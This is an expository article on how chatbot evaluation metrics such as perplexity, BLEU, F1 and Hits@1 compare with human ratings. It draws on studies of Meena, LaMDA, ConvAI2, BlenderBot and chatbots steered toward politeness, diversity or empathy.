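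In another conversation, Meena claimed to live in southern Arizona and to surf there regularly. Arizona has no coast, and a model with lower perplexity might avoid that mistake. But it would probably still claim to live somewhere, because people on social media often mention where they live. Lower perplexity makes a chatbot sound more like the people whose writing it was trained on, even when it says things about itself that are true only of people.

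XiaoIce, Microsoft's Chinese-language chatbot, shows that a chatbot can have other good qualities and still score low on SSA. Its designers aimed for empathy and long-term engagement, and volunteers found that its replies showed empathy and personality, but it had the lowest SSA of all the chatbots tested in free conversation. Adiwardana and colleagues cautioned that the comparison may have been unfair to XiaoIce, partly because they had no clear way to reset it between conversations.

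In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) described Google's next chatbot. They trained networks with up to 137 billion parameters to predict dialogue and web text, and tested the quality of the networks' replies on Meena's 1,477 contexts. Larger networks generally gave more sensible and specific replies, which is consistent with the Meena result, because larger networks usually predict text better. Safety hardly improved with size. Thoppilan and colleagues had expected this, since the training text contained both safe and unsafe remarks, and a network that only minimizes perplexity learns to produce both.

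Thoppilan and colleagues, who included several of Meena's creators, listed perplexity among the automatic metrics that may not correlate well with human judgement, and they used human ratings to evaluate LaMDA. Training the networks further on workers' ratings improved safety and raised sensibleness to 92.3%. They estimated that a network trained only to predict text might have to be several orders of magnitude larger to match that sensibleness score. They also added a rating for interestingness, because a reply can be sensible and specific and still say nothing useful, such as advice to throw a ball by picking it up and then throwing it.

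## ConvAI2 and BlenderBot: why perplexity does not settle how well a chatbot talks

All eight versions of Meena in Google's comparison used the same decoding method, so the study could not show how much decoding matters compared with perplexity. Decoding varied in two other cases. In ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot contest, many teams competed, each with its own network and decoding method. For BlenderBot, released in 2020, Facebook's researchers kept one network fixed and changed only the decoding method.

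### The persona task and its three scores

*The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)*, by Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019), describes a task in which two strangers chat to get to know each other. Each speaker receives a persona, a list of about five facts such as "I have four children". Crowdworkers wrote the training conversations by playing such roles. The organizers scored the entries on 1,015 further conversations that the teams could not see.

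One score was perplexity. Another, Hits@1, was the percentage of contexts for which a program ranked the recorded reply first among 20 candidates, where guessing would give 5%. The other 19 candidates were replies taken at random from elsewhere in the dataset.

The last score, F1, measured word overlap. If a generated reply of *g* words and a reference of *f* words have *m* words in common, precision is *m/g*, recall is *m/f*, and F1 combines the two:

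$$F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2m}{g+f}$$

Suppose the reference is "i am married and like to read". The reply "my wife and i enjoy novels" means nearly the same but shares only two words with it, so its F1 is 4/13, or 0.31. The nonsensical reply "i am you to do and your is like" shares five words and scores 10/16, or 0.63.

The organizers found this weakness during the contest. They built that nonsensical sentence from common words in the training data and used it as the reply to every context. It got an average F1 of 19.6 out of 100 on the hidden test, higher than any team's score.

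### The leaderboard and the human ratings

The AI company Hugging Face led on all three scores, with a perplexity of 16.28 (the next best was 29.01), a Hits@1 of 80.7 and an F1 of 19.5. Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) describe the company's entry in *TransferTransfo*. They started from GPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on books, and trained it further on the persona conversations. They also trained it to tell the recorded reply from random ones, the skill Hits@1 measures. They suggest that its perplexity was so low partly because the conversations contain stock greetings and phrases copied from the personas. A model can lower its perplexity a lot by predicting such passages well, without getting better at conversation.

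Seven teams qualified for the human round, and six took part. Crowdworkers chatted with each program for four to six turns, then rated how much they had enjoyed the conversation on a scale from 1 to 4. Each program received 100 ratings.

| Finalist, in final order | Perplexity | Hits@1 | F1 | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | none | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 |
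| Little Baby | none | 64.8 | none | 2.44 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | none | 16.01 | 1.92 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | none | 18.39 | 1.60 |
| *Organizers' retrieval baseline* | none | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 |
| *People* | – | – | – | 3.48 |

These results are evidence against F1 and Hits@1 as measures of dialogue quality. ADAPT Centre had the second-highest F1 in the contest and the lowest human rating, while the retrieval baseline had a very low F1 and tied with the third-placed team in human ratings. The winner identified the recorded reply only 17% of the time.

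The ConvAI2 results are much less informative about perplexity, because the leaderboard has no perplexity for Lost in Conversation or Little Baby. The other four finalists ranked in the same order by perplexity as by rating, except that Mohd Shadab Alam and Happy Minions, whose perplexities were close, swapped places. Four entries are too few to establish a correlation, and Dinan and colleagues say that the contest did not produce enough data to measure one.

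*Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, the 2020 paper on BlenderBot, nevertheless cites ConvAI2 as evidence that the model with the lowest perplexity doesn't always win. That may be true, but the leaderboard doesn't show this. Lost in Conversation also built its entry on GPT, so its perplexity could have been close to Hugging Face's, or even lower.

### Why people preferred the winner

The organizers could not at first explain why Hugging Face had lost. Repetition did not seem to be the reason, since 97% of its replies were unique, compared with 86% of those from the winner, Lost in Conversation. Two annotators then rated a sample of the conversations again without knowing which program was which. Both preferred Lost in Conversation, and a common complaint was that the Hugging Face program asked too many questions. In its 100 conversations, it had begun a reply with a question word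 107 times, while people had done so 12 times. Dinan and colleagues tentatively concluded that asking so many questions had lowered its ratings.

*What makes a good conversation?* (2019), by See, Roller and colleagues, gives a reason to doubt that the number of questions was the whole problem. They trained a chatbot on the same persona conversations and varied how often it asked questions. People enjoyed it most when 65.7% of its replies contained a question, although only 28.8% of the human replies in the data did. Even when nearly every reply contained one, just 11.9% of crowdworkers said it asked too many. The two studies counted questions differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Hugging Face's questions may have been badly chosen as well as numerous. The organizers saw chatbots ask about things users had already told them. One asked what a user did for a living after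 the user had mentioned working on computers.

Perplexity could easily miss an excess of questions. With beam search and a control on repetition, See and colleagues' chatbot asked a question in 50% of its replies before they adjusted the rate, compared with 28.8% in its training data. This is probably because stock questions such as "do you have any pets?" have few variants, as "I don't know" does, while statements about oneself vary far more. Beam search looks for the single most probable reply, so a network could give questions the right total probability and still produce too many of them.

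A pairwise test suggests that the winner's lead was modest. In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) showed judges two complete conversations side by side and asked which speaker they would rather talk to for a long time. With the original contest conversations, Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face by 54% to 46%. They also had each program talk to itself. Hugging Face's conversations quickly degenerated, and Lost in Conversation won by 81% to 19%.

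As with Meena's repetition, held-out perplexity gives no warning of such a collapse. If *D* is the decoding procedure, *q* the network's probabilities and *u* the other speaker's next turn, the context of a live conversation grows as follows:

$$c_{t+1} = \big(c_t,\; D(q(\cdot\mid c_t)),\; u_{t+1}\big)$$

Perplexity measures *q* on contexts that people wrote. The quality of a conversation also depends on *D* and on how well *q* works in contexts that the program has helped to write. A human partner can steer the conversation back to normal, which may be why Hugging Face's program did much better when talking with people than when talking with itself.

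### Changing the search and keeping the network

Greedy search, the simplest form of decoding, takes the most probable token at every step. Suppose that, after "Where do you go to relax?", a network gives "i" a probability of 0.5 and "the" 0.4. The most probable next token is "surf" after "i", at 0.3, and "beach" after "the", at 0.9. Greedy search starts with "i" and produces "i surf", which has a probability of 0.15. Beam search keeps several partial replies at once. With a beam of two, it keeps both openings and finds "the beach", which has a probability of 0.36.

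Kulikov and Miller (2018), in *Importance of Search and Evaluation Strategies in Neural Dialogue Modeling*, compared greedy search, beam search and a wider search on the ConvAI2 data, using one network with a perplexity of 24.84. They collected ratings of about 50 conversations per method and adjusted them for harsh and generous raters. Greedy search scored 2.30 out of 4 and beam search 2.70. The difference is only suggestive, since each score has an uncertainty of about 0.25 and the unadjusted averages were closer, at 2.56 and 2.67. The wider search found even more probable replies but scored no higher, at 2.67.

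Controlling repetition had a clearer effect. See and colleagues lowered the scores of word pairs their chatbot had already used, without retraining the network. This greatly improved its ratings on every quality they measured, including fluency and how well it seemed to listen. A version they also retrained to ask more questions matched the contest winner's unadjusted rating of 3.1. Their original network had a perplexity of 26.83 on the public validation conversations, compared with 17.51 for Hugging Face's, though the two may have used different tokens.

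### BlenderBot's replies get longer

Facebook's researchers tested more decoding settings on a network with 2.7 billion parameters. They had trained it on Reddit discussions and then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on four smaller sets of conversations that emphasize personality, empathy and knowledge, including ConvAI2's persona conversations.

Beam search tends to produce short replies because each extra token multiplies the probability of a reply by a number below 1. The researchers countered this by preventing the program from ending a reply before it had produced a minimum number of tokens. In another version, a second network predicted a suitable minimum from the conversation. They also tried blocking any sequence of three tokens that had already occurred in the reply or the conversation.

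The BlenderBot researchers compared settings cheaply by having the chatbot talk to itself and using the pairwise test from Li and colleagues, with about 140 judgements per comparison. The network and its held-out perplexity were the same throughout.

| Setting | Compared with | Share of judges preferring the setting |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum of 5 tokens | no minimum | 52% |
| Minimum of 10 tokens | no minimum | 68% |
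| Minimum of 20 tokens | no minimum | 83% |
| Minimum of 40 tokens | no minimum | 82% |
| Predicted minimum of 10, 20, 30 or 40 | no minimum | 81% |
| Blocking repeats in reply and context | no blocking | 59% |
| Beam of 10 | beam of 1 (greedy search) | 55% |
| Beam of 10 | beam of 30 | 58% |
| Beam of 10 | sample-and-rank, Meena's method | 48% |
| Beam of 10 | sampling from the 40 most probable tokens | 50% |

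Only minimum lengths of 10 tokens or more, including the predicted minimum, made a statistically significant difference. Beam search with a suitable minimum did about as well as sampling, so it need not produce the dull replies seen in the Meena study. The researchers chose a minimum of 20 tokens, which raised the average reply from 9.5 tokens to 21.3, compared with 18.0 for people talking to each other.

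Claims for new decoding methods also need careful checking. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer and Kazdan, 2025) reanalyzed the human ratings behind min-p, a sampling method whose inventors had presented it as better than standard methods. It found that the original analysis had omitted data and used statistical tests incorrectly, and that min-p had no advantage in quality or diversity. Held-out perplexity could not have settled this dispute because it does not depend on the sampling method.

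### BlenderBot against Meena

The researchers then collected conversations between BlenderBot and crowdworkers, and judges compared them with Meena conversations that Google had published. The two questions were whom the judge would prefer to talk to for a long conversation (engagingness) and which speaker sounded more human (humanness). The perplexities in the table are averages over the four fine-tuning datasets, and they are comparable because these networks share a vocabulary.

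| BlenderBot version | Perplexity | Preferred to Meena: engagingness | Preferred to Meena: humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion, Reddit training only | 13.71 | 53% | 56% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, no minimum length | 8.98 | 50% | 46% |
| 2.7 billion, fine-tuned, minimum of 20 tokens | 8.98 | 75% | 65% |
| 9.4 billion, fine-tuned, minimum of 20 tokens | 8.59 | 67% | 66% |

The second and third rows show the same network without and with a minimum response length. Adding the minimum turned a tie with Meena on engagingness into a 75% to 25% win, and a narrow loss on humanness into a 65% to 35% win. Both versions have the same perplexity, so a developer who looked only at that measure would have missed the improvement.

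The comparison with Meena has some weaknesses. Google's own employees held the Meena conversations, knowing which chatbot they were using, and Google removed some toxic conversations before publication. Judges may also have partly rewarded length for its own sake, since they were reading transcripts and Meena's replies averaged only 10.4 tokens. However, the crowdworkers also wrote longer messages to BlenderBot when its replies had a minimum length, averaging 16.3 tokens instead of 11.3. The researchers take this as a sign of interest, although people may match the length of the messages they receive.

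Human judges can also miss flaws. In 100 conversations, the best version of BlenderBot used "do you have" 110 times, while people used it 6 times in the same number of utterances. The judges hardly penalized this, probably because each conversation was short and they judged it separately, but someone who talked to the chatbot every day would soon notice. BlenderBot also scored 49% on engagingness to human speakers' 51%, but its creators said that open-domain conversation was much further from solved than this suggested.

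### Comparing networks when decoding is fixed

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts human text, so its defenders can reply that it was never meant to rank decoding methods, and that a developer can choose the network first and the decoding method afterwards. Facebook's researchers accept part of this defense. They describe Meena's correlation as holding for a fixed decoding scheme, but argue that training data and decoding matter as well.

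BlenderBot's fine-tuning results support using perplexity to measure dialogue quality. Fine-tuning lowered the 2.7-billion-parameter model's average perplexity from 13.71 to 8.98 and raised its engagingness score against Meena from 53% to 75%. But perplexity was useful here because the test conversations, which came from the same four datasets as the fine-tuning data, were the kind that the judges liked. On Reddit discussions, fine-tuning might well have raised perplexity, which would then have wrongly ranked the fine-tuned model below the original.

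The comparison between model sizes is weak evidence against perplexity. The 9.4-billion-parameter model had lower perplexity than the smaller one on all four datasets, but it did worse on engagingness when each was compared with Meena, and the smaller model won 56% of their direct comparisons. However, their average perplexities differed by only about 4%, and they were level on humanness. The researchers had also tuned the decoding settings on the smaller model, which may have put the larger one at a disadvantage.

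A method called retrieve and refine is harder to reconcile with a defense of perplexity. One program finds a human-written reply in the training data that might suit the context, and the network receives it as input before generating its own. With a 90-million-parameter network, this raised the average perplexity from 13.76 to 14.16. When both chatbots had a minimum reply length of 20 tokens, judges preferred retrieve and refine by 56% to 44%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the researchers removed the minimum from both and collected new conversations, its lead was significant, despite its higher perplexity.

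In each comparison, both chatbots used the same decoding settings, yet the one with the higher perplexity did at least as well. Its lead was clearer under some settings than others. The retrieved replies probably made short, dull output more interesting, and setting a minimum length had much the same effect without them. Using the same decoding settings is therefore not always enough to make perplexity a reliable guide, and developers need to compare models under the settings that users will encounter.

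Perplexity can still be useful for discarding weak models. Dinan and colleagues needed automatic scores to cut 23 entries to a number that people could rate, and they expected training on any of the three scores to improve an untrained network. They thought the scores had difficulty separating models that were already similar. Retrieval chatbots have no perplexity, so they need another kind of test. One of them was the judges' favorite when Li and colleagues compared seven chatbots on the persona task.

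## Polite, diverse and steered chatbots: judging replies meant to differ from the original

In ConvAI2 and the BlenderBot study, the recorded conversations were broadly the kind that the developers wanted their chatbots to have. But a company might train a customer service chatbot on old logs in which staff were often rude, and researchers have tried to stop chatbots from giving the dull replies that people often give. Developers then steer the model by changing its training, internal state or decoding so that its replies differ from the recorded ones in a chosen way. If the steering works, scores that compare the chatbot with the recorded replies can get worse as a result.

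### When the recorded reply is rude

Suppose a customer asks to return a jacket, and the recorded reply is "no can't you read the sign". An unsteered chatbot answers "no can't you see the sign", which shares five of its six words and three of its five word pairs with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is 0.71. A chatbot steered towards politeness answers "sorry but the sign says no". This reply also refuses the return and mentions the sign, but shares only three words and one word pair with the reference, so its BLEU-2 is 0.32.

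Embedding similarity might narrow the gap, but an exact copy of the rude reply would still get the highest possible score. If the two replies scored about the same, as replies with "love" and "hate" can, the score would not show that the steering had any effect.

Held-out perplexity has a similar problem. Suppose that 60% of the human replies in a test set are rude, and that an unsteered model also gives rude replies 60% of its probability. Steering lowers this to 5% and changes nothing else. Each rude reply is then 12 times less probable than before, and each polite one 2.375 times more probable. The average negative log-probability of a recorded reply rises by

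$$0.6\,\ln\frac{0.60}{0.05}+0.4\,\ln\frac{0.40}{0.95}=1.49-0.35=1.14$$

If the unsteered model matched the human data exactly, the steered model's divergence from that data is also 1.14 nats. With ten-token replies, that adds 0.114 nats per token, which raises perplexity by 12% (e^0.114 ≈ 1.12), for example from 20 to 22.4. The steering worked as intended, but a model that had become slightly worse at predicting every reply could show the same increase.

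More thorough steering makes the result look worse. Perplexity rises by 23% if only 1% of the model's replies are rude, and it is infinite if the model can never be rude.

### Two ways to adjust the scores

One remedy is to score the model only on test replies that have the desired quality. In the example, the steered model's perplexity on the polite replies is 8% lower than the unsteered model's. The same filter can apply to BLEU, with only polite replies as references.

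The 8% improvement comes entirely from the model being polite more often, not from better predicting what a polite person would say. To measure that prediction alone, an evaluator can divide the probability of each polite reply by the total probability that the model gives to polite replies, which is 0.40 before steering and 0.95 after it. The original and steered models then score the same, as they should, because steering changed only how often the model is polite. The evaluator has to estimate these totals by sampling replies and labeling them.

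Perplexity on polite replies also barely reflects the rudeness that remains, since removing the last 5% of rude replies would lower it by only another 0.5%. Filtering discards the contexts that drew rude replies, too. If these were mostly complaints and insults, the test no longer covers the situations where politeness matters most. For some goals, there are hardly any suitable human replies. A developer who doesn't want a chatbot to say that it lives in Arizona, as Meena did, will find few recorded replies in which the speaker says it is a computer program.

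The other remedy is to use the unsteered model to score the steered model's replies, given their contexts, which checks whether the replies are still natural things to say. The unsteered model also gives polite replies a fair amount of probability, so steering worsens this score only slightly. The table compares four models, assuming that polite and rude replies are equally varied and all ten tokens long. The last three columns show changes relative to the unsteered model.

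| Rude share of the model's replies | Same tone as the recorded reply | Held-out perplexity, all test replies | Held-out perplexity, polite test replies | Perplexity of the model's own replies under the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | infinite | infinite | −2% |
| 60% (unsteered) | 52% | – | – | – |
| 5% | 41% | +12% | −8% | +2% |
| 0% | 40% | infinite | −9% | +2% |

A chatbot that is always rude matches the tone of the recorded reply most often, which tends to raise its BLEU score. Its replies also have the lowest perplexity under the unsteered model, because rude replies are more common. This perplexity measures how natural a reply is, not whether the steering worked, and it is also lower for stock phrases.

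In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used DialoGPT, Microsoft's chatbot, to test how informative a reply's perplexity given its context is. In a version of ConvAI2's Hits@1 test that used everyday conversations, the recorded reply had the lowest perplexity of the 20 candidates 17.6% of the time. Having a model predict the context from the reply instead raised this to 45.7%. A generic reply is probable in almost any context, but it gives little clue to which context it came from.

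Neither version helped much in choosing the better of two machine-written replies. Across 1,000 pairs, judges preferred the reply with the lower perplexity 53.9% of the time, or 54.8% with the backward version. Scoring replies under an unsteered model can therefore help catch irrelevant ones, but it hardly shows which relevant reply people would prefer.

### Polite replies to lines from films

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Polite Dialogue Generation Without Parallel Data*, tested BLEU on chatbots steered towards politeness. Their base chatbot learned from 245,000 conversations in film scripts. There were no polite versions of these conversations to learn from, so they trained a classifier to recognize politeness in requests from Wikipedia editors and users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They then tried three methods of steering:

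- Fusion averages the base network's word probabilities with those of a language model that learned only from polite sentences and does not see the context.
- Label fine-tuning adds a label to each training context that indicates how polite the recorded reply was. When the chatbot is in use, the developer sets the label to "polite".
- Polite-RL uses reinforcement learning, with the classifier's politeness score for each sampled reply as the reward, while the network also continues to learn from the recorded replies.

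Two other systems, included for comparison, only retrieve replies. One picks a polite line from the films that shares words with the context. The other picks from ten stock phrases, such as "no problem." and "can you elaborate?"

Each system replied to the same 300 contexts. Two crowdworkers rated every reply from 1 to 5 for politeness and for quality, defined as coherence and relevance to the context. BLEU-4 compared the replies with the original film lines and is reported here on a scale of 0 to 100.

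| System | Politeness, rated by people | Quality, rated by people | Politeness score from the classifier | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base chatbot | 3.11 | 3.42 | 0.49 | 1.05 |
| Fusion | 3.23 | 3.05 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Label fine-tuning | 3.63 | 3.39 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| Polite-RL | 3.50 | 3.54 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| Retrieved polite lines | 3.57 | 3.15 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| Ten stock phrases | 3.66 | 2.99 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

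Of the six chatbots, the unsteered base chatbot had the highest BLEU score, although people rated it the least polite. Polite-RL had the highest quality rating. It was significantly more polite than the base chatbot, but the difference in quality was not statistically significant. A developer who chose by BLEU would have kept the base chatbot and given up a clear gain in politeness without any gain in quality.

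But BLEU did follow the quality ratings to some extent, with a correlation of 0.79 across the six systems (p = 0.06). With so few systems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.05 to 0.98. BLEU's correlation with the politeness ratings, calculated from the same table, was about −0.5.

Fusion, the retrieved lines and the stock phrases, whose replies often ignored the context, had the lowest BLEU. BLEU separated them from the other three systems, whose quality ratings were close together, so it worked as a rough check on relevance. The steering may also have been too mild to affect BLEU much. The base chatbot's replies averaged a nearly neutral 3.11 out of 5 for politeness, so the polite chatbots had less to change than one trained on mostly rude replies.

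Niu and Bansal used perplexity only to confirm that their base chatbot was about as good as earlier ones. For this test they trained a separate copy with the earlier chatbots' vocabulary so that the perplexities would be comparable.

The classifier's scores correlated with people's politeness ratings at 0.83, which suggests that an automatic measure of the desired quality can be useful. But the classifier gave Fusion and Polite-RL the same score, while people found Polite-RL more polite. It had also been used to train all three steered chatbots, so it was not an independent measure. With one variant of the reinforcement learning, the chatbot ended up giving a few very polite, very generic replies. Some contexts also leave little room for politeness. The researchers point out that "My name is XX" is a better answer to "What's your name?" than an elaborate reply about one's humble name.

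### Avoiding dull replies

Developers can also steer a chatbot away from dullness. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, changed how a chatbot chooses its reply. A standard chatbot looks for the reply *r* with the highest probability in context *c*. Theirs also subtracts credit for replies that are common in general:

$$\text{score}(r)=\ln p(r\mid c)-\lambda \ln p(r)$$

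Suppose "I don't know" has a probability of 0.30 in this context and 0.20 over all contexts, while "i love the beach" has 0.07 and 0.001. The standard method picks "I don't know". With λ at 0.5, the scores are −0.40 and 0.80, so the new method picks "i love the beach". A second version of the method first lists the most probable replies, then favors those from which a network can best predict the context. By Bayes' theorem, both versions have the same goal of high mutual information between context and reply.

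Vinyals and Le evaluated their chatbot by perplexity, but Li and colleagues decided against it because their model was "designed to steer away from the standard" model. Held-out perplexity would not have reflected the change anyway, because they trained the network in the ordinary way and used the new formula only during decoding.

"A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models" used BLEU instead of perplexity, and BLEU rose along with the human ratings. On Twitter conversations, the second version of the paper's method raised BLEU from 4.31 to 5.22. The number of different word pairs, divided by the number of words, rose from 0.107 to 0.270. Judges compared replies to 1,000 contexts and significantly preferred the new method, though they had been instructed to prefer specific replies to generic ones.

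BLEU suited this goal because the test set had several references per context, and the researchers had selected conversations partly for being interesting. The references therefore already had the quality the researchers wanted, as polite replies do when they are used to score a polite chatbot. The researchers had also used BLEU to tune the method's settings, including one that controls length. This tuning probably accounts for part of the method's lead.

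Later results on ordinary test sets support this explanation. In a 2020 comparison by Ko and colleagues, the first version of the method had a lower BLEU-1 than standard beam search on both datasets, with 0.124 against 0.146 on PersonaChat (the persona conversations used in ConvAI2) and 0.094 against 0.100 on DailyDialog. But people rated its replies as more relevant and more informative on both datasets. Its replies were often short, so the brevity penalty may explain part of the BLEU-1 gap.

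Diversity alone is not a good substitute for BLEU. In the Twitter test, two older systems based on machine translation used more varied word pairs than the new method, but judges liked their replies much less. BLEU was not fully reliable either, since it scored one of these older systems slightly higher than the standard neural chatbot, while the sizes of the judges' preferences suggest the opposite order.

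### Training for a longer conversation

A year later, several of the same researchers rejected both measures in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation* (Li, Monroe and colleagues, 2016). They wanted conversations that keep going, and argued that a good next turn for this purpose need not be the most probable one. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other and rewarded turns that were unlikely to draw a stock reply such as "I have no idea", did not repeat the speaker's previous turn, and fit the conversation. They measured fit with the probability of the turn given the context and the probability of the previous turn given the new one, which are the forward and backward checks that Gao's team later tested.

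A footnote reports BLEU scores on 2,500 contexts with one reference each. The standard chatbot scored 1.17, the mutual information method 1.44 and the new chatbot 1.28. People's preferences between the last two depended on how much of the conversation they saw.

| What judges compared | Preferred the new chatbot | Preferred the mutual information method | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of single replies | 40% | 36% | 24% |
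| How easy single replies were to answer | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Quality of five-turn conversations | 72% | 12% | 16% |

BLEU ranked the two chatbots in the opposite order to the judges of whole conversations. The judges had no significant preference on single replies, so BLEU's main fault here was that it scored replies instead of whole conversations. In the five-turn conversations, each chatbot talked to a copy of itself, and as with Hugging Face's ConvAI2 entry, the difference between the chatbots might have been smaller with human partners.

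The new chatbot often ended its replies with a question. When asked how old it was, it said "I'm 16, why are you asking?" Ending with a question makes a reply easier to answer, but users may tire of it, as they seem to have done in ConvAI2. The researchers acknowledged that handwritten rewards cannot cover everything that makes a conversation good.

According to the same footnote, BLEU and perplexity are highly correlated in text generation. But one can improve while the other gets worse, so it can matter which one a developer uses.

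### Very high perplexity and better ratings

The 2020 chatbot by Ko and colleagues, for example, predicts a point in a space of meanings and then writes out the corresponding reply. On PersonaChat, its held-out perplexity was between 1,000 and 10,000. A standard network can reach about 38, so the new model typically gave each recorded token a probability at least 26 times lower. The table shows the other results on PersonaChat. People rated relevance and informativeness from 0 to 3. The researchers multiplied the two ratings for each reply and averaged the products to get a score for useful information.

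| Method | BLEU-1 | Embedding similarity | Relevance | Informativeness | Useful information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network, beam search | 0.146 | 0.854 | 1.09 | 0.98 | 1.43 |
| Standard network, sampling | 0.148 | 0.851 | 1.05 | 1.39 | 1.65 |
| Mutual information | 0.124 | 0.838 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.54 |
| Predicting a point in a space of meanings | 0.191 | 0.871 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.97 |

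The new model did far worse than the standard network on perplexity, but better on BLEU, embedding similarity and human judgments. Ko's team say its perplexity was high because they did not train it to predict the words of a reply from the context. The part of the model that writes the reply had learned to reproduce one reply from each point, so it probably gave very little probability to other replies, including good ones.

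The model's high embedding similarity may partly result from its training objective. Training a model to predict a point with the smallest squared error pushes it towards the average of the possible replies, and embedding similarity also favors a compromise between them. The training objective and the metric use different spaces, but an average in one may often be close to the average in the other.

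The model also had weaknesses. On DailyDialog, people rated its replies as slightly less relevant than those of the standard network with beam search (1.18 against 1.25), though more informative (1.45 against 0.73). In a separate check of its PersonaChat replies, 11% had grammatical errors that made them hard to understand, and another 18% had minor errors. Beam search almost never made such errors. The main ratings did not cover grammar, so they may have slightly overstated the new model's quality.

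### Influencing the other speaker

Su, Jhan and colleagues (2021), in *Put Chatbot into Its Interlocutor's Shoes*, steered a chatbot by its effect on its conversation partner. One goal was to make the partner give longer replies, another was to make the partner express a particular emotion, and a third was to make the partner use words from a certain group, such as foods. The chatbot practiced on other chatbots and received the reward

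$$R=\lambda R_{\text{goal}}+(1-\lambda)R_{\text{coherence}}$$

where the first part measures the partner's response. The second part is the probability that a separate language model, GPT-2, gives to the chatbot's reply in its context. It is there to keep the chatbot from saying anything at all that gets the desired response.

The researchers reported conditional perplexity, which is the perplexity of the chatbot's own replies given the context. They also had 19 people answer the chatbot's replies and rate their relevance from 1 to 5. These are the results for the goal of longer replies:

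| Practice partner | Partner's reply length in words, before and after training | Conditional perplexity after training | Relevance, rated by people | Length of people's replies in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | about 50 | 3.10 | 5.82 |
| GPT-2 chatbot | 7.12 → 9.50 | 31.82 | 2.10 | 6.05 |
| Chatbot trained on film dialogue | 3.74 → 10.14 | 110.59 | 2.31 | 2.74 |
| Retrieval chatbot | 12.77 → 19.79 | 76.55 | 1.52 | 5.90 |
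| All three | – | 39.68 | 2.79 | 7.21 |

Conditional perplexity rose with two of the practice partners, and people did find those chatbots' replies less relevant. With the GPT-2 partner, perplexity fell from about 50 to 32, which should mean more natural replies, but the relevance rating also dropped by a full point. This may be because the coherence measure rewarded replies to which GPT-2 assigned high probability, so training could lower perplexity without making the replies more relevant. The chatbot's replies had also become more alike.

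Conditional perplexity still tracked relevance to some extent. When the goal was to make the partner sound anxious, conditional perplexity fell to between 27 and 40, and relevance ratings rose to between 3.21 and 4.21. When the goal was to make the partner talk about food, perplexity rose to between 69 and 98 and relevance fell, as the chatbot often just asked "What is your favorite food?" Across the original chatbot and the 12 trained ones that people rated, lower conditional perplexity went with higher relevance, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. In a run without the coherence reward, perplexity went above 10,000 and the chatbot gave almost identical replies unrelated to the context.

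Success with a simulated partner was a poor predictor of success with people. The chatbot trained with the film-dialogue partner nearly tripled the length of that partner's replies, but people's replies to it averaged only 2.74 words, less than half the length of their replies to the original chatbot. A developer who relied on simulated partners would have judged this chatbot the study's greatest success, so the desired quality also needs to be tested with people.

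### Steering towards empathy

Recent work on larger language models uses the same kinds of measures. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, steered Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, towards empathy in text-message conversations. They left the model's weights unchanged. Instead, they ran the model on supportive and on dismissive messages, averaged its internal activations for each group, and took the difference as a steering vector *v*. While the model was reading a conversation and writing its reply, they added a multiple of this vector to the activations *h* at one layer:

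$$h' = h+\alpha v$$

The researchers chose the steering strength α on 100 conversations, using two automatic scores: the probability, according to a classifier, that a reply was positive in sentiment, which stood in for empathy, and the reply's perplexity. Without steering, the sentiment score was 0.50 and perplexity was 18. At a strength of 2 they were 0.92 and 55, and at 2.5 they were 0.96 and 90. At higher strengths the sentiment score fell, while perplexity reached 450 at a strength of 4. The researchers settled on 2 because going to 2.5 raised the sentiment score only slightly but raised perplexity a lot.

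Although perplexity had tripled at this strength, people who rated replies from 1 to 5 found the steered ones more natural, with an average of 3.50 against 2.38 without steering. Steered replies also scored higher for fitting the context (3.38 against 2.42) and for suitable emotional tone (3.50 against 2.38). These averages come from 10 to 46 replies per method, and Chebrolu and colleagues list significant differences from a prompted model and a cruder form of steering, but none from the unsteered model. The ratings therefore give no sign that steering made replies less natural, and only weak evidence that it made them more natural.

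Perplexity disagreed with human judgment in both of these last two studies. It improved with the GPT-2 partner even though relevance got worse, and it got much worse with the empathy vector even though the ratings went up. Perplexity was still useful for setting an upper limit on steering strength, because a rise from 18 to 450 would be hard to explain by a change of tone.

Positive sentiment is also a doubtful measure of empathy. A cheerful reply to bad news is positive but unkind, and even a reply to good news can be too warm. In one conversation, the model told a friend who had only mentioned some roommates, "You have grown up into such an amazing person." A sentiment classifier would rate this reply as positive, but the raters gave it 2 out of 5 for naturalness.

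In longer conversations, the share of positive replies rose from 33% in the baseline to about 78% with steering, but it was also about 78% without any steering, so something other than the steering vector must have caused most of the rise. Measures of the desired quality therefore need a comparison with the same setup minus the steering as much as perplexity does.

### Measuring the change and the quality of the reply

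A developer who wants replies unlike the recorded ones needs one measure of the wanted quality and another of whether the replies are still natural and relevant. *Taming the Beast* (Madotto, 2021) used this approach for chatbots steered towards particular styles and topics. People judged separately how human the replies sounded and whether they had the intended style. The automatic measures were perplexity under GPT-2 and the accuracy of a style classifier. This classifier was separate from the model that did the steering, which avoids the lack of independence in the politeness study.

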